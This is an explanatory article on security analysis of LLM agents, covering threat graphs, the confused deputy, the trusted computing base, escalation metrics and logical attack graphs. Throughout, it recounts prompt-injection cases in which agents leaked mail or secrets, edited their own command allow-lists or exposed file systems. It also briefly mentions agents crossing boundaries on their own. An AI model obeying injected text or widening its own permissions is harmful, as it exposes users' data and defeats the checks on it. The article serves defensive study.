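# Threat graphs, escalation routes and the minimal trusted computing base in LLM agent systems

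## What are the parts of an LLM agent, and what does it mean to trust one of them?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text. An LLM agent runs such a model in a loop and connects it to other software, so that the model's output can trigger actions such as searching a mailbox, changing a file or sending a message. Agents read web pages, emails and documents that strangers can write, and they have permissions that those strangers lack. Anyone who can get the right text into the model's input may therefore be able to use the agent's permissions.

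Researchers study this problem with causal threat graphs, which show how compromising one part of an agent system leads to compromising the next. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, uses one. Researchers combine these graphs with a much older idea, the trusted computing base, which is the set of components that a system's security depends on.

### The agent loop

Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, describe agentic computing as AI models that call tools repeatedly, in a loop, on behalf of a human user. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as fetching a page, reading a file or running a command. Their example is a user who asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarize what happened and save the summary to a text file. The loop for that request runs roughly like this:

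1. The request goes into the context, which is all the text the model sees when it chooses its next step. The developer's standing instructions and the descriptions of the available tools are already there.
2. The model produces a plan, or at least a next step: search the mail for the name of the event.
3. It writes that step as a tool call, a short piece of structured text with the name of a function and its arguments.
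4. Ordinary software around the model reads the call and runs the mail search.
5. The same software appends the result, here the text of the matching emails, to the context, and the model runs again over the longer text.

The loop repeats until the model produces an answer instead of another call. The model only writes text, and the surrounding software turns some of that text into actions, so the model has no direct access to the mailbox or the disk. The context from which the model picks its next action now includes the emails, which the user did not write.

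Agents increasingly get their tools through shared standards. The best known is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to servers that offer tools. Each tool comes with a plain-language description, which goes into the context so that the model can use the tool. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that these descriptions are instructions from outside that are meant to shape the agent's behavior.

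Two kinds of storage also supply text to the context. A retrieval store is an indexed collection of documents, such as a company's internal manuals. Software picks passages from it that seem relevant and adds them to the context. Long-term memory is text that the agent saves in one session and reads back in a later one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists what an agent has that a bare model lacks: tool interfaces, a memory store, channels to other agents, credentials for external systems, a file system and persistent state. It argues that the attack surface grows as the product of these additions rather than their sum. Nobody has measured this, but the additions can interact. For example, a sentence that arrives through one tool can be saved in memory and affect a different tool the next week.

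### Instructions and data in one context

Conventional computers can keep instructions separate from data. A processor can mark a region of memory as non-executable, so data stored there can't run as code. Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which text typed into a form ran as a database command. Programmers now have mature defenses against it, such as sending the command and the data separately.

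The developer's rules, the user's request, a tool description and a stranger's email all reach an LLM as one sequence of text, and the model has to infer which parts to act on. Developers can train the model to give some sources priority over others, which makes it less likely to obey the wrong text but does not guarantee that it won't.

Prompt injection exploits this. In direct prompt injection, the user gives the model hostile instructions, usually to get around the developer's rules. In indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in content the agent will read, and the model follows them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) traces the direct kind to user input and the indirect kind to tool outputs and retrieved documents. It treats memory poisoning, in which an attacker gets text into the agent's stored memory, as a separate attack.

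An example of the indirect kind is a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with a user's email and documents. Christodorescu and colleagues include it among eleven case studies of real attacks. The attacker sent the victim a message containing a hidden prompt. When the victim asked Copilot to summarize the message, the prompt entered the context and Copilot followed it. Copilot searched for sensitive information, such as the victim's other emails, using the victim's own permissions, so the attacker didn't need a password. It then encoded what it found in invisible characters and put the result inside a harmless-looking link. When the victim clicked the link, the data went to the attacker.

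*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) argues that safety training can't be relied on to make a model refuse injected instructions, because it mostly teaches models to refuse obviously malicious requests, and injected instructions seldom look like that. In the paper's example, an agent has access to a database, and a document planted in its retrieval store instructs it to leak credentials while still giving an innocuous answer to the user's question.

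A developer also cannot forbid the agent from acting on anything it reads. Suppose a user asks for a summary of an issue on GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent opens the issue, finds that it depends on a second one, and summarizes both. Text on a web page has changed what the agent does, and this helps the user. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish this from an attack by where the text came from and how far it changed the task. An agent usually has little information about where text came from, since text in the context carries no reliable record of its origin.

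An injection ends with the session if the system keeps nothing between sessions, but memory lets it keep doing damage in later ones. The same case studies describe an attack on the ChatGPT app for macOS in which a document or website planted instructions in the app's saved memories. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server by loading an invisible image whose web address contained their text.

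### Privilege and its escalation

In ordinary computing, a privilege is a right to perform a particular operation on a particular resource. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, Anderson (1972) sets out these rights as a matrix. Each row is a subject (a user or program that acts), each column is an object (a file, device or program that the subject acts on), and each cell lists the permitted operations, such as read, write or execute. Let M(s, o) be the set of operations in the cell for subject s and object o. A request by s to perform operation r on o is authorized exactly when r is in M(s, o).

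Under the principle of least privilege, whoever fills in the matrix gives each subject only the rights that its authorized task requires. This limits the damage that mistakes and attacks can do, but does not prevent them.

Least privilege is harder to apply to agents than to ordinary programs. A phone app does a fixed job, so its developer can work out the permissions in advance, but an agent's job depends on what the user types. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on GitLab issue 745 that some work is finished. Within the user's GitLab account, the agent needs only to reach that issue and write in its comment box. If the user next asks for a summary of the issue, the permissions the agent needs change, and its context now contains text from the page. Wiping the context before working out the new permissions would be safe, but the agent would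 lose everything it had learned.

Agents have often had far more access than they needed. Devin, a coding agent, had a testing tool that could make any local port reachable from the internet. An attacker used a web page to get the agent to start a web server that exposed its whole file system, and then to publish the server's address.

Privilege escalation means gaining rights that the policy did not grant. Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph, is a literal example. It could edit its own settings file, which included the list of commands it could run without asking. An injected prompt told it to add malicious commands to that list, and adding them changed the agent's cell in the matrix.

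In the Copilot case no cell changed, because Copilot had the right to read the victim's mail both before and after the attack. The attacker gained the use of that right. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), a taxonomy of threats, puts prompt injection among attacks on an agent's reasoning and planning, and privilege escalation among threats to its actions and tools. An attack like the one on Copilot combines elements of both, which computer security has called the confused deputy problem since the 1980s.

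### The confused deputy

The name comes from Hardy's short 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, which recounts an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler was in a directory called SYSX and kept a statistics file there, so the staff gave it a license to write files in that directory. Users could also give the compiler the name of a file to receive debugging output. The company's billing records were in SYSX too, and a user who had learned the name of the billing file supplied it as the place for the debugging output. When the compiler tried to open the file, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had the license, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

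The user had no right to write to that file but got the compiler, which had that right, to do it. Hardy argues that this happened because the compiler "serves two masters". It had one authority from the user who ran it and another from its license, and no way to specify which one to use for a given file.

The compiler could not refuse every name in SYSX, because some users might have legitimate reasons to use files there. A list of forbidden files would need updating whenever a new sensitive file was added. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but soon found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without permission to use the billing file would have no capability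 for that file to pass.

An agent is in the same position as the compiler, but an outsider can control more of what it does. The compiler ran fixed code and the outsider chose only a file name, whereas an email containing injected instructions can give an agent the whole plan, including what to look for, how to encode it and where to send it.

### The reference monitor

Tymshare's operating system checked whether the compiler was allowed to write to the billing file, and it was. The access matrix rule takes a subject, an object and an operation, but not the person the subject is acting for or the text that prompted the request. So a check can work correctly and still let a confused deputy through if it checks the wrong thing.

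A check that works perfectly is hard enough to build. Anderson was writing about large shared computers on which one of the legitimate users might be hostile, and proposed what he called a reference monitor, which enforces the authorized relationships between subjects and objects. The mechanism that implements it has to meet three requirements:

- It must be tamper-proof. If an attacker can alter the check, its verdicts are worthless.
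- It must always be invoked. If some programs can skip the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standard.
- It must be small enough for people to analyze and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it meets the first two requirements.

Anderson tried the test on a commercial system of the time, the HIS 635 computer running GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which made it a sort of reference monitor, but the system suspended that confinement while most of the operating system ran. If the operating system itself counted as the monitor, then the monitor had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and testers had already broken into it several times. Anderson also put little faith in break-in tests as proof of security, writing that when testers fail to get in, all anyone can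 conclude is that the security of the system is unknown.

Agents break the same requirements. Amp's editable settings file fails the first. Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, asked for human approval before running many shell commands that could send data out, but it ran the network command ping without asking. An injected prompt made the agent leak secrets by putting them in a web address that ping looked up. Christodorescu and colleagues class that flaw as one of least privilege and information flow, but it can also be described as a check that was not always invoked.

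### The trusted computing base

The Orange Book, which the US Department of Defense published in 1983 and revised in 1985, sets out criteria for evaluating the security of computer systems. It defines the trusted computing base (TCB) as all the hardware, firmware and software protection mechanisms that together enforce a computer system's security policy. A reference monitor may make up the whole TCB or only its core. Designers should make the TCB as simple as its job allows, and build it so that the parts outside it don't need to be trusted. When they add security to a finished system, the TCB tends to include most of that system.

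Lampson (1990), in *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security*, gives a definition that is easier to apply. A component is trusted if the system cannot meet its specification unless that component works, and the TCB is the set of all such components. Everything that a component in the TCB depends on is therefore in the TCB too. Lampson gives an elevator as an example of a system with a small TCB. The software that schedules the cars may be very complicated, but a simple brake stops any car that exceeds a fixed speed, whatever else goes wrong. The brake does not depend on the scheduling software, so nobody has to trust that software for safety.

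A trusted component is one that the system relies on, so its failure could break the system's security. Calling it trusted doesn't mean it won't fail. A component that does its job is "trustworthy", and Lampson treats the two as separate tasks: keep the trusted set small, then establish that each member is trustworthy. Some later writers blur this distinction. Christodorescu and colleagues, for example, at one point define the trusted computing base (TCB) as the parts whose integrity an attacker cannot affect. That definition would exclude a settings file that an attacker can rewrite, even though the agent's security depends on it. Lampson's definition is more useful for finding weak points, because under it the file is trusted but not trustworthy. Whether the language model itself has to be in the TCB is disputed.

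A TCB is also always relative to a stated property. Lampson notes that a power supply has to be trusted for availability, since the system stops without it. It may not matter for keeping files secret. In an agent, if the property is that no file outside a project folder changes, the trusted components are those that control writing to files. If the property is that no private email leaves the company, the code that displays the agent's answers must also be trusted, because in the ChatGPT attack the data left through an image that the app loaded, and in the Copilot attack it left through a link.

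For an agent, the property usually concerns whether an untrusted source can reach a privileged action. An untrusted source is a point where someone without authority over the system can put text or data into it. A privileged action is one whose consequences require authority, such as sending private data out or changing files. The questions are which routes text can take from an untrusted source to a privileged action, and how few components must be trusted to block all of them.

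## How is an attack path through tools, memory and retrieval drawn as a graph?

A graph is a set of points, called nodes, joined by arrows, called edges. In *SoK*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun use a "causal threat graph" to trace an attack from the text an outsider plants to the damage the agent does. Each node is a stage of the agent's pipeline, such as retrieval, or a state of the system, such as a modified file. An edge from one node to another means that compromising the first can lead to compromising the second.

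Each edge carries a note of the technique the attacker uses and of any precondition. One of the survey's scenarios has a coding assistant that can browse the web and run shell commands. A user asks it to find trending Python projects and set one up. An attacker has added a line to a project's README file, addressed to AI systems, telling them to download and run a program. Drawn as a graph, this takes two edges:

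- README → command written by the model. The technique is indirect prompt injection, and the precondition is that the assistant copies the README into its context.
- Command written by the model → program running on the user's machine. The technique is tool execution, and the precondition is that nothing checks the command first.

The graph also marks the edges where a defense could interrupt the attack. Here, a content filter could be placed on the first edge and a validation step on the second. Preconditions are useful because an engineer can check whether a particular system meets them. *SoK* lists typical ones: writable memory for attacks through memory, write access to the document collection for attacks on a retrieval index, and over-broad access tokens for attacks on cloud services.

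In a causal threat graph, an analyst who knows the system draws an arrow wherever one part could influence the next in a way that helps an attacker. "Causal" has a weaker meaning here than in statistics, where a causal model lets researchers estimate how much changing one variable would change another. The analyst doesn't need data to draw an arrow, and the arrow doesn't show how often the step succeeds. The graph will also be missing any connection the analyst overlooks.

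Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe five reference paths:

- **P1, direct prompt to tool misuse.** Someone types a prompt that makes the model issue a harmful tool command.
- **P2, indirect content to model to tool.** Instructions hidden in a web page, file or email make the model call a tool against policy. The attacker may plant them hours or days earlier.
- **P3, cross-tool pivot.** The attacker uses one tool to prepare the way for another. For example, a code-execution tool writes a file that a file reader later loads. Each step can look harmless by itself.
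- **P4, index poisoning to query to response.** A planted document enters the retrieval store, and a later query brings it up. The usual result is a false answer or a leak, but the text may also trigger tool calls.
- **P5, multi-agent hop.** A compromised agent passes malicious prompts or forged messages to other agents.

*SoK* presents these as covering the majority of observed exploits, but does not count exploits by path.

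### An office assistant

Consider an assistant that reads a user's incoming mail and opens web pages the user points it to. It also searches a store of company documents and old mail, keeps notes between sessions, reads the user's private files, sends mail and runs commands. Its graph has eight nodes:

- E, incoming mail
- W, a web page
- R, the retrieval store
- M, long-term memory
- F, the private files
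- C, the model with its context
- S, sending mail
- X, running a command

E and W are untrusted sources, because strangers can write there. S and X are privileged actions. Nine edges join the nodes.

| Edge | What passes along it | Precondition |
|---|---|---|
| E→C | Text of a message | The assistant opens the message |
| W→C | Text of a page | The user asks about the page |
| E→R | Text of a message | Software indexes incoming mail |
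| R→C | A stored passage | The passage matches a later query |
| C→M | A note | The model may save notes without approval |
| M→C | A saved note | Software loads the note into the context |
| F→C | Private data | The model may read the files |
| C→S | A message and its recipient | The model may write to any address |
| C→X | A command | The model may run commands |

The missing edges are assumptions as well. No edge enters F, so neither a stranger's text nor a command run through X can change the private files. No edge runs from C to W, because the user supplies the web addresses. If the model could choose them, it could put private data into an address, and the request for the page would send that data to whoever runs the site. Many real assistants would need both edges.

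The routes E→C→S and W→C→X are examples of P2, and E→R→C→S is an example of P4. The graph has no P1 route because the user is assumed to be trusted, and no P5 route because there is only one agent. Attacks on the assistant's memory are harder to classify. *SoK* lists them under P3 and P5, but a poisoned note needs no second agent, so it doesn't fit P5. It fits P3, a pivot between tools, only if saving a note counts as using a tool.

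### Privilege-Escalation Distance

Dehghantanha and Homayoun also propose a way to measure such a graph, the Privilege-Escalation Distance (PED). Let U be the set of untrusted inputs and P the set of privileged actions. Let dist(u, p) be the number of edges on the shortest directed path from u to p. Then:

PED = the minimum of dist(u, p) over all u in U and p in P

The routes to S in the office assistant have these lengths:

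| Route | Steps |
|---|---|
| E→C→S or W→C→S | 2 |
| E→R→C→S | 3 |
| E→C→M→C→S or W→C→M→C→S | 4 |

The routes to X have the same lengths, so the assistant's PED is 2.

PED counts edges, and an edge need not be a barrier to escalation, so a higher PED doesn't always indicate more barriers, although *SoK* says it does. Suppose a developer adds a component between the model and both tools that reformats each call and passes it on. Every route to S or X is now one edge longer, so PED rises to 3, but the attacker's email still works because the component checks nothing. A real check can also leave PED unchanged. If the developer instead adds a strict rule about recipients and the analyst records it as a note on C→S, the shortest route still has two edges.

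PED can also rise while a route stays open. If the developer blocks E→C and W→C completely, PED rises from 2 to 3, but mail still reaches the model through R. The attacker sends a message on a subject the user is likely to ask about and waits for a query to retrieve it. The rise from 2 to 3 is therefore not a security result. An infinite distance would be one, at least for the graph as drawn, because by the usual convention it means that no route exists.

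PED also depends on how finely the analyst draws the system. The reference design in *SoK* has an optional planner, which breaks a task into steps before the model chooses an action. An analyst who draws the planner as a separate node on every route gets a higher PED for the same software than one who includes it in C. The PEDs of two products are therefore comparable only if analysts followed the same rules in drawing both graphs.

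The definition gives every edge a weight of one "unless otherwise specified", so it allows better weights. If p is the chance that an attacker gets past an edge, the edge's weight could be −log p. The route with the lowest total weight would then be the one most likely to succeed, provided the steps succeed or fail independently. As an invented example, suppose a filter lets 5% of injections through E→C, half of those sent through the retrieval store reach the model, and every later step succeeds. The three-step route is then ten times as likely to work as the two-step route, but PED measures only the shorter one.

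Real values for p are hard to get. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, builds an attack graph from published experiments but does not assume that a success rate from one experiment applies in another. The rates also depend on how hard the attacker tries. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, describes a test in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defenses and kept adjusting their prompts. Most of the defenses had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. A p measured with a fixed list of attacks may therefore be far too low.

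### Memory and the second session

The four-step route passes through C twice. *SoK* specifies a directed acyclic graph, in which no sequence of edges leads back to its starting point, but C→M→C starts and ends at C. The assistant's memory therefore cannot be drawn this way in the reference graph.

Allowing the cycle would not solve the problem. Anyone who can use E→C→M→C→S can already use E→C→S, so memory never gives an attacker access to a new action in the plain graph. In practice memory can, because sessions differ in what the agent reads and which tools it has.

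Suppose the developer splits the assistant's work between two sessions that share the same memory. The morning session reads mail and saves notes, but cannot send mail or run commands. The afternoon session can send mail, but opens no messages or web pages and does not use the retrieval store. In the actual attack, a message gets the morning session to save a note containing instructions for the afternoon session. The plain graph does not show this route, because it merges the two sessions into one node C and shows E→C→S, which neither session contains. An engineer who inspects each session separately finds no route at all.

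The solution is to split C by session. Let C1 be the model with its context in the morning and C2 the same in the afternoon. The route becomes:

E→C1→M→C2→S

The path still has four steps but no longer repeats a node, and memory is now essential to it. If the afternoon session also writes notes, M has to be split too, or C2→M would create a new cycle. M1 is then memory after the first session, M2 is memory after the second, and the edge M1→M2 represents notes that stay in place.

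The attack on ChatGPT's saved memories carried over between sessions in this way. OpenClaw, an autonomous agent that keeps its memory in files on the user's device, has the same weakness. According to *ASTELD* (2026), a framework for classifying agents that uses OpenClaw as its case study, an injection can make the agent change those files, and the malicious behavior then survives a restart. In a graph with a single C, the agent before the restart and the agent after it would be the same node.

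### Conditions that must hold together

The plain graph has a second problem. If F is deleted, the assistant has no private files left to leak, but PED stays at 2 because F is not on any route from E or W to S. The graph measures whether a stranger could make the assistant send a message, but a leak also requires private files.

The edge E→C carries a stranger's instruction, and F→C carries a secret. A leak requires both to reach the model, and then a way to send the secret out. In the best-known statement of this condition, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) argues that an agent is open to data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally.

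For the office assistant within a single session, leaving memory aside, the condition for a leak through S is:

Leak = (E→C or W→C or (E→R and R→C)) and F→C and C→S

Each edge in the formula counts as true when it is open and its precondition holds. The formula uses "or" between routes the attacker can choose from and "and" between conditions that are all necessary. An ordinary graph can express only "or", since any one path to a node is enough to reach it. To represent a leak, the graph also needs an "and" node, which is reachable only when all its inputs are. Logical attack graphs, which software derives from a description of the system, contain both kinds of node.

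An analyst could instead write "private data is already in the context" as a precondition on C→S. That records the requirement but doesn't show where the private data came from, and PED doesn't account for the precondition.

"And" conditions help the defender, because removing any one of them stops the leak. Cutting off untrusted text means dealing with mail, web pages and the retrieval store, but closing either F→C or C→S would be enough to prevent a leak through S. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers demonstrated this kind of theft, and writes that vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the route by which data could leave. Sometimes the task requires one of the conditions. Lecture slides from UT Austin give the example of an agent that reviews code submitted by strangers. The agent has to read untrusted content, so the developer has to remove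 the secrets or the network access instead.

Exits are easy to miss. Willison points out that any tool that can make a web request can be one, as the image and the link were in the ChatGPT and Copilot attacks. In the office assistant, X would be a second exit if its commands could reach the network, and the last term of the formula would become "C→S or C→X". A single tool can also meet all three conditions. GitHub's MCP server let an agent read public issues that anyone could file, read private code repositories, and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed private data.

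The three conditions describe only data theft. A stranger who gets the assistant to delete files through X needs no secret and no way to send data out, so that harm has a different formula. Willison acknowledges this limit and recommends Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (October 2025), which covers more kinds of harm. Under that rule, an unsupervised agent should have at most two of three properties within a session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally.

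Because the rule counts properties within a session, it can miss attacks that pass through memory. The morning session above reads strangers' mail and can save notes, so it has the first and third properties. If the afternoon session can read F and send mail, it has the second and third. Each session satisfies the rule, yet an instruction in a note from the morning can cause the afternoon session to send out a private file. Memory can also carry private data. For example, one session reads a private file and saves a password in its notes, and a later session, without access to F, loads the note, reads a stranger's email and sends out the password. Meta describes a new session as one with a fresh context window. For the rule to work with memory, it must treat a note as untrusted if untrusted text may have influenced it, and as private if it may contain private data.

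An attack may also need two pieces of hostile text, neither of which does anything alone. Matsuoka analyzes a scenario in which an agent's shared memory, or a software add-on, contains a dormant destructive rule that an ordinary-looking email later activates. In the office assistant, M→C and E→C would both have to carry their text in the same session. Deleting the email afterwards leaves the rule in memory, where another trigger could activate it. Matsuoka found no public record, up to August 5, 2026, of an attack that completed the whole sequence, although experiments have demonstrated the individual mechanisms.

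### When an action counts as escalation

The graph shows that a stranger's email could lead the assistant to send a message, but not whether a particular message was improper, since users also ask the assistant to send mail. Permissions don't distinguish these cases either, because the assistant is allowed to send mail in both, just as Copilot was allowed to read the victim's mail.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a definition based on the user's request. The paper models an agent as a function that takes its current context and a new input, which may be a user's query, a tool result or a passage from a retrieval store. The function returns a natural-language reply and a set of invocation actions, each either a tool call with its arguments or a message to another agent. A round of execution is the agent loop for a single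 query q, and it ends when no agent produces a new action.

Let T(q) be the minimal set of invocation actions required to fulfill q. An agent commits privilege escalation if, at any point in the round, it produces an action τ such that:

τ ∉ T(q)

Suppose the user asks the office assistant to summarize today's mail. T(q) contains the calls that read today's messages, and any use of S is escalation. If the user instead asks it to accept Anna's invitation, T(q) includes a message to Anna. Sending the same message to a different address is still escalation, because the arguments are part of the action.

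Ji and colleagues show why tool-call arguments matter by attacking CaMeL, a defense in which one model plans the tool calls from the user's request alone and a separate model processes untrusted text. In a smart-home test, the owner asked the agent to give their daughter access to the front door, using an ID from a recent message. CaMeL planned the right calls in the right order, so a list of the tools called would have looked normal. But text the attacker had added to the message replaced the ID, and the agent gave access to the wrong person.

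The model has five kinds of action, three coming into an agent and two going out, and Ji and colleagues derive one attack vector from each.

| Attack vector | Action in the model | In the office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | User's query | None, since the user is trusted |
| Indirect prompt injection | Result from a tool | E→C and W→C |
| Poisoning of a retrieval store | Retrieved passage | R→C |
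| Confused deputy | Message between agents | Needs a second agent |
| Unauthorized action by a third-party agent | Tool call | Needs a second agent |

M→C belongs with R→C, because the paper treats an agent's memory as a specialized retrieval database.

A demonstration of the confused deputy used AIOS-AutoGen, a framework in which agents can broadcast messages to one another. A third-party search agent had a hidden instruction to ask, before each search, for the front door to be unlocked. The search agent had no access to the lock, but when it broadcast the request, the agent that controlled the lock opened the door. An injection in retrieved content could also make a search agent without the hidden instruction send the request.

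The definition depends on an oracle, an imagined judge that knows T(q) for every request. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that T(q) is often not known in advance. In some cases, the request alone cannot determine it. For example, a user might tell an agent to follow a recipe on a web page. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) treats actions that come from such a page as authorized within the scope the user delegated. Nobody can list the required actions until the agent reads the page, and even then someone must decide which of the page's instructions belong to the recipe.

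There may also be more than one minimal set. If the assistant can find a phone number in either old mail or a private file, searching one of them is enough. If an oracle chooses the mail, searching the file counts as an escalation, even when no attacker is involved. Read literally, the definition also covers a pointless web search. The paper limits this problem by assuming that agents escalate only when hostile input prompts them to. That assumption may not hold, since Matsuoka includes autonomous boundary crossing among the incidents that have already happened in operation.

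In other cases the definition is too permissive. T(q) is a set, so it does not record order or repetition. If the user asks an agent to pay an invoice and the agent makes the same payment twice, both calls belong to T(q). *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) instead defines semantic privilege escalation over the whole sequence of calls, so each call may be individually authorized while their combined effect goes beyond what the user intended. That definition covers the double payment, but someone still has to specify what the user intended.

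*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) defines escalation in a way that is closer to the threat graph. An outside attacker escalates privileges by gaining unauthorized access to the user's private data or by performing actions that require the user's permission. An analyst can mark those data and actions on the graph before any request arrives, but needs the request to tell whether the user gave permission. SEAgent, the defense that Ji and colleagues build on their own model, checks the routes information takes during a run against fixed rules, without computing T(q).

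## How can escalation routes be derived from a description of the system?

An analyst can draw a graph as small as the office assistant's by hand, but if they forget an edge, they also miss every route that uses it. Network security researchers ran into this problem in the 1990s and responded by writing programs that compute the graph. The user supplies facts about a particular system, such as which machines can connect to which, and the program combines them with general rules about what attackers can do. In 2025 a group at Ben-Gurion University adapted one of these programs to LLM agents.

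### From network states to logical statements

Phillips and Swiler built an early attack-graph tool in 1998. Each node in their graphs was a state of the entire network, stored as a set of variables, and each edge was an attacker's action that changed that state. Sheyner and colleagues later produced similar graphs with a model checker, a program that explores a system's possible states and reports any sequence that breaks a stated property.

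Graphs of whole-network states can grow very large, because n yes-or-no variables can describe 2ⁿ states. Ou, Boyer and McQueen (2006), in *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation*, tried Sheyner's tool on a network of 10 machines with five vulnerabilities each. The tool ran for about 15 minutes and produced a graph with 10 million edges. Many paths in such a graph differ only in the order of the attacker's unrelated steps.

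*Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* (Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik, 2002) avoids most of this work by assuming monotonicity, meaning that a successful exploit never undoes the preconditions of another. Because attackers never lose what they have gained, the program can ignore the order of their steps and record only what they can gain. The work then grows polynomially with the size of the network instead of exponentially.

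A node can then be a single statement, such as "the attacker can run code on the web server", instead of a description of the whole system's state. Ou, Boyer and McQueen call this kind of graph a logical attack graph.

### Facts and rules in MulVAL

These graphs are built on MulVAL, a program published a year earlier (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005). MulVAL uses Datalog, a simple logic language from database research, for both its facts and its rules. For example, the fact `hacl(internet, webServer, tcp, 80)` means that the network lets traffic from the internet reach port 80 on the web server. Scanners on each machine supply many of the facts.

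A Datalog rule has its conclusion to the left of the symbol `:-` and its conditions to the right. Words that start with a capital letter are variables. This is MulVAL's rule for moving from one machine to the next:

```
netAccess(P, H2, Protocol, Port) :-
    execCode(P, H1, Priv),
    hacl(H1, H2, Protocol, Port).
```

The rule means that if P can run code on machine H1, and the network lets H1 connect to a port on machine H2, then P can reach that port. The comma between the two conditions means "and". Two rules with the same conclusion express "or".

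In effect, the program starts from the facts, applies every rule whose conditions hold, adds the conclusions as new facts, and repeats until there are no new facts to add. It must stop because the rules can't introduce new names, and with n names, a predicate that takes k arguments can have at most nᵏ facts. MulVAL also records each step and builds the graph from that record. Each use of a rule becomes an "and" node, and each derived fact becomes an "or" node.

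Three rules are enough to find the leak in the office assistant:

```
reached(Y) :- reached(X), flow(X, Y).
private(Y) :- private(X), flow(X, Y).
leak(Z)    :- reached(X), private(X), flow(X, Z), exit(Z).
```

`reached` means that a stranger's text can get to a node, and `private` means that private data can. The facts are the nine edges, written as `flow`, together with `reached(e)`, `reached(w)`, `private(f)` and `exit(s)`. In the first round the program derives `reached(c)`, `reached(r)` and `private(c)`. In the second round it derives `leak(s)`, among other facts. The loop between the model and its memory does not make the program run forever, because the program adds `reached(c)` only once. Without `private(f)`, the program still derives `reached(s)` but not `leak(s)`. Privilege-Escalation Distance could not distinguish these two cases.

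On a 2005 desktop computer, MulVAL analyzed a simulated network of 2,000 machines in 15.8 seconds, not counting the scans. It also analyzed part of a real network with 700 users, where the scanner found four bugs on the workstations. The analysis showed that only one of them, in the libpng image library, would let an outsider get at users' files. Exploiting the other three required an account on the machine, and the administrators trusted everyone who had one. The administrators patched libpng and could leave the other bugs unpatched, which saved them a reboot.

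### Facts about agents

Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *ATAG*, keep MulVAL's engine and give it new facts and rules, for applications in which several agents work together. The main facts are these:

| Fact | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `inputAgent` | The agent receives the user's input |
| `outputAgent` | The agent delivers the final text or action |
| `execCode` | The agent can use a certain tool |
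| `hacl` | One agent passes data directly to another |
| `dataFlow` | Data gets from one agent to another through shared storage |
| `externalInteraction` | The agent exchanges data with something on the internet |
| `llmEngine` | The agent runs on a certain model |
| `vulExists` | A certain attack works on a certain model |
| `missingGuardrail` | The agent lacks a certain safeguard |

Each `hacl` or `dataFlow` fact also names a channel, which can be short-term memory, long-term memory or a direct connection from one agent's output to the next agent's input. But the paper's rules accept any channel, so they treat a note that lasts for weeks the same as a message that lasts a second. They would distinguish the office assistant's morning and afternoon sessions only if the analyst modeled each session as a separate agent.

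The `vulExists` facts come from a database that the group built because there was no public catalogue of model vulnerabilities like the CVE list for ordinary software flaws. The database has 44 records covering 37 model versions, drawn from three papers and the group's own attacks. Each record lists the attack, the model version, the technique, the tools involved, the kind of harm and, where available, the success rate. One record describes Phantom, an attack that plants a single malicious file in a retrieval store. It succeeded 64% of the time against an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

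Once MulVAL has produced the graph, ATAG lists the attack paths in it. The algorithm starts a path at every rule in the first layer, where an attack can begin. It extends each path one rule and one conclusion at a time, and copies the path whenever a conclusion feeds more than one further rule. A path is complete when its last conclusion feeds no further rule.

The list of paths can get very long. Ou, Boyer and McQueen showed that a logical attack graph grows only with the square of the number of machines, but the number of paths through it can grow exponentially. MulVAL's original path lister ran into this problem on a real network of just 20 machines. ATAG's algorithm also doesn't check whether a conclusion is already on the path, so it would never finish if the rules produced a loop, for instance between two agents that write to each other's memory. Neither of the paper's two cases has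 a loop, and Gandhi and colleagues leave larger systems to future work.

### From an injected request to a false itinerary

The first case is a trip planner with three agents that run in sequence, all using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The first agent extracts the destination, dates and interests from the user's request, the second researches the city on the web, and the third writes the itinerary.

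A user asks for a five-day cultural trip to Palermo. An attacker adds a sentence to the request telling the planner to prefer content from a particular travel blog. Hidden text on the blog praises a place called "Lucky Bar Office" as one of the best bars in Palermo, but gives coordinates in the Austrian Alps. The research agent passes on the recommendation and coordinates, and the traveler's itinerary then includes the location the attacker chose.

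ATAG derives this route with three rules:

1. The city-selection agent is vulnerable to prompt injection, because it is the input agent, it doesn't sanitize its input, and its model is vulnerable to an attack listed as "Malicious Link Injection".
2. The research agent is vulnerable to excessive agency, meaning that an attacker can make it do more than its job. It receives data from the first agent, it has contact with the internet, and its model is vulnerable to "Malicious External Interaction".
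3. The itinerary agent is vulnerable to misinformation, because it receives data from the research agent, it delivers the final output, and its model is vulnerable to "Malicious Content Retrieval".

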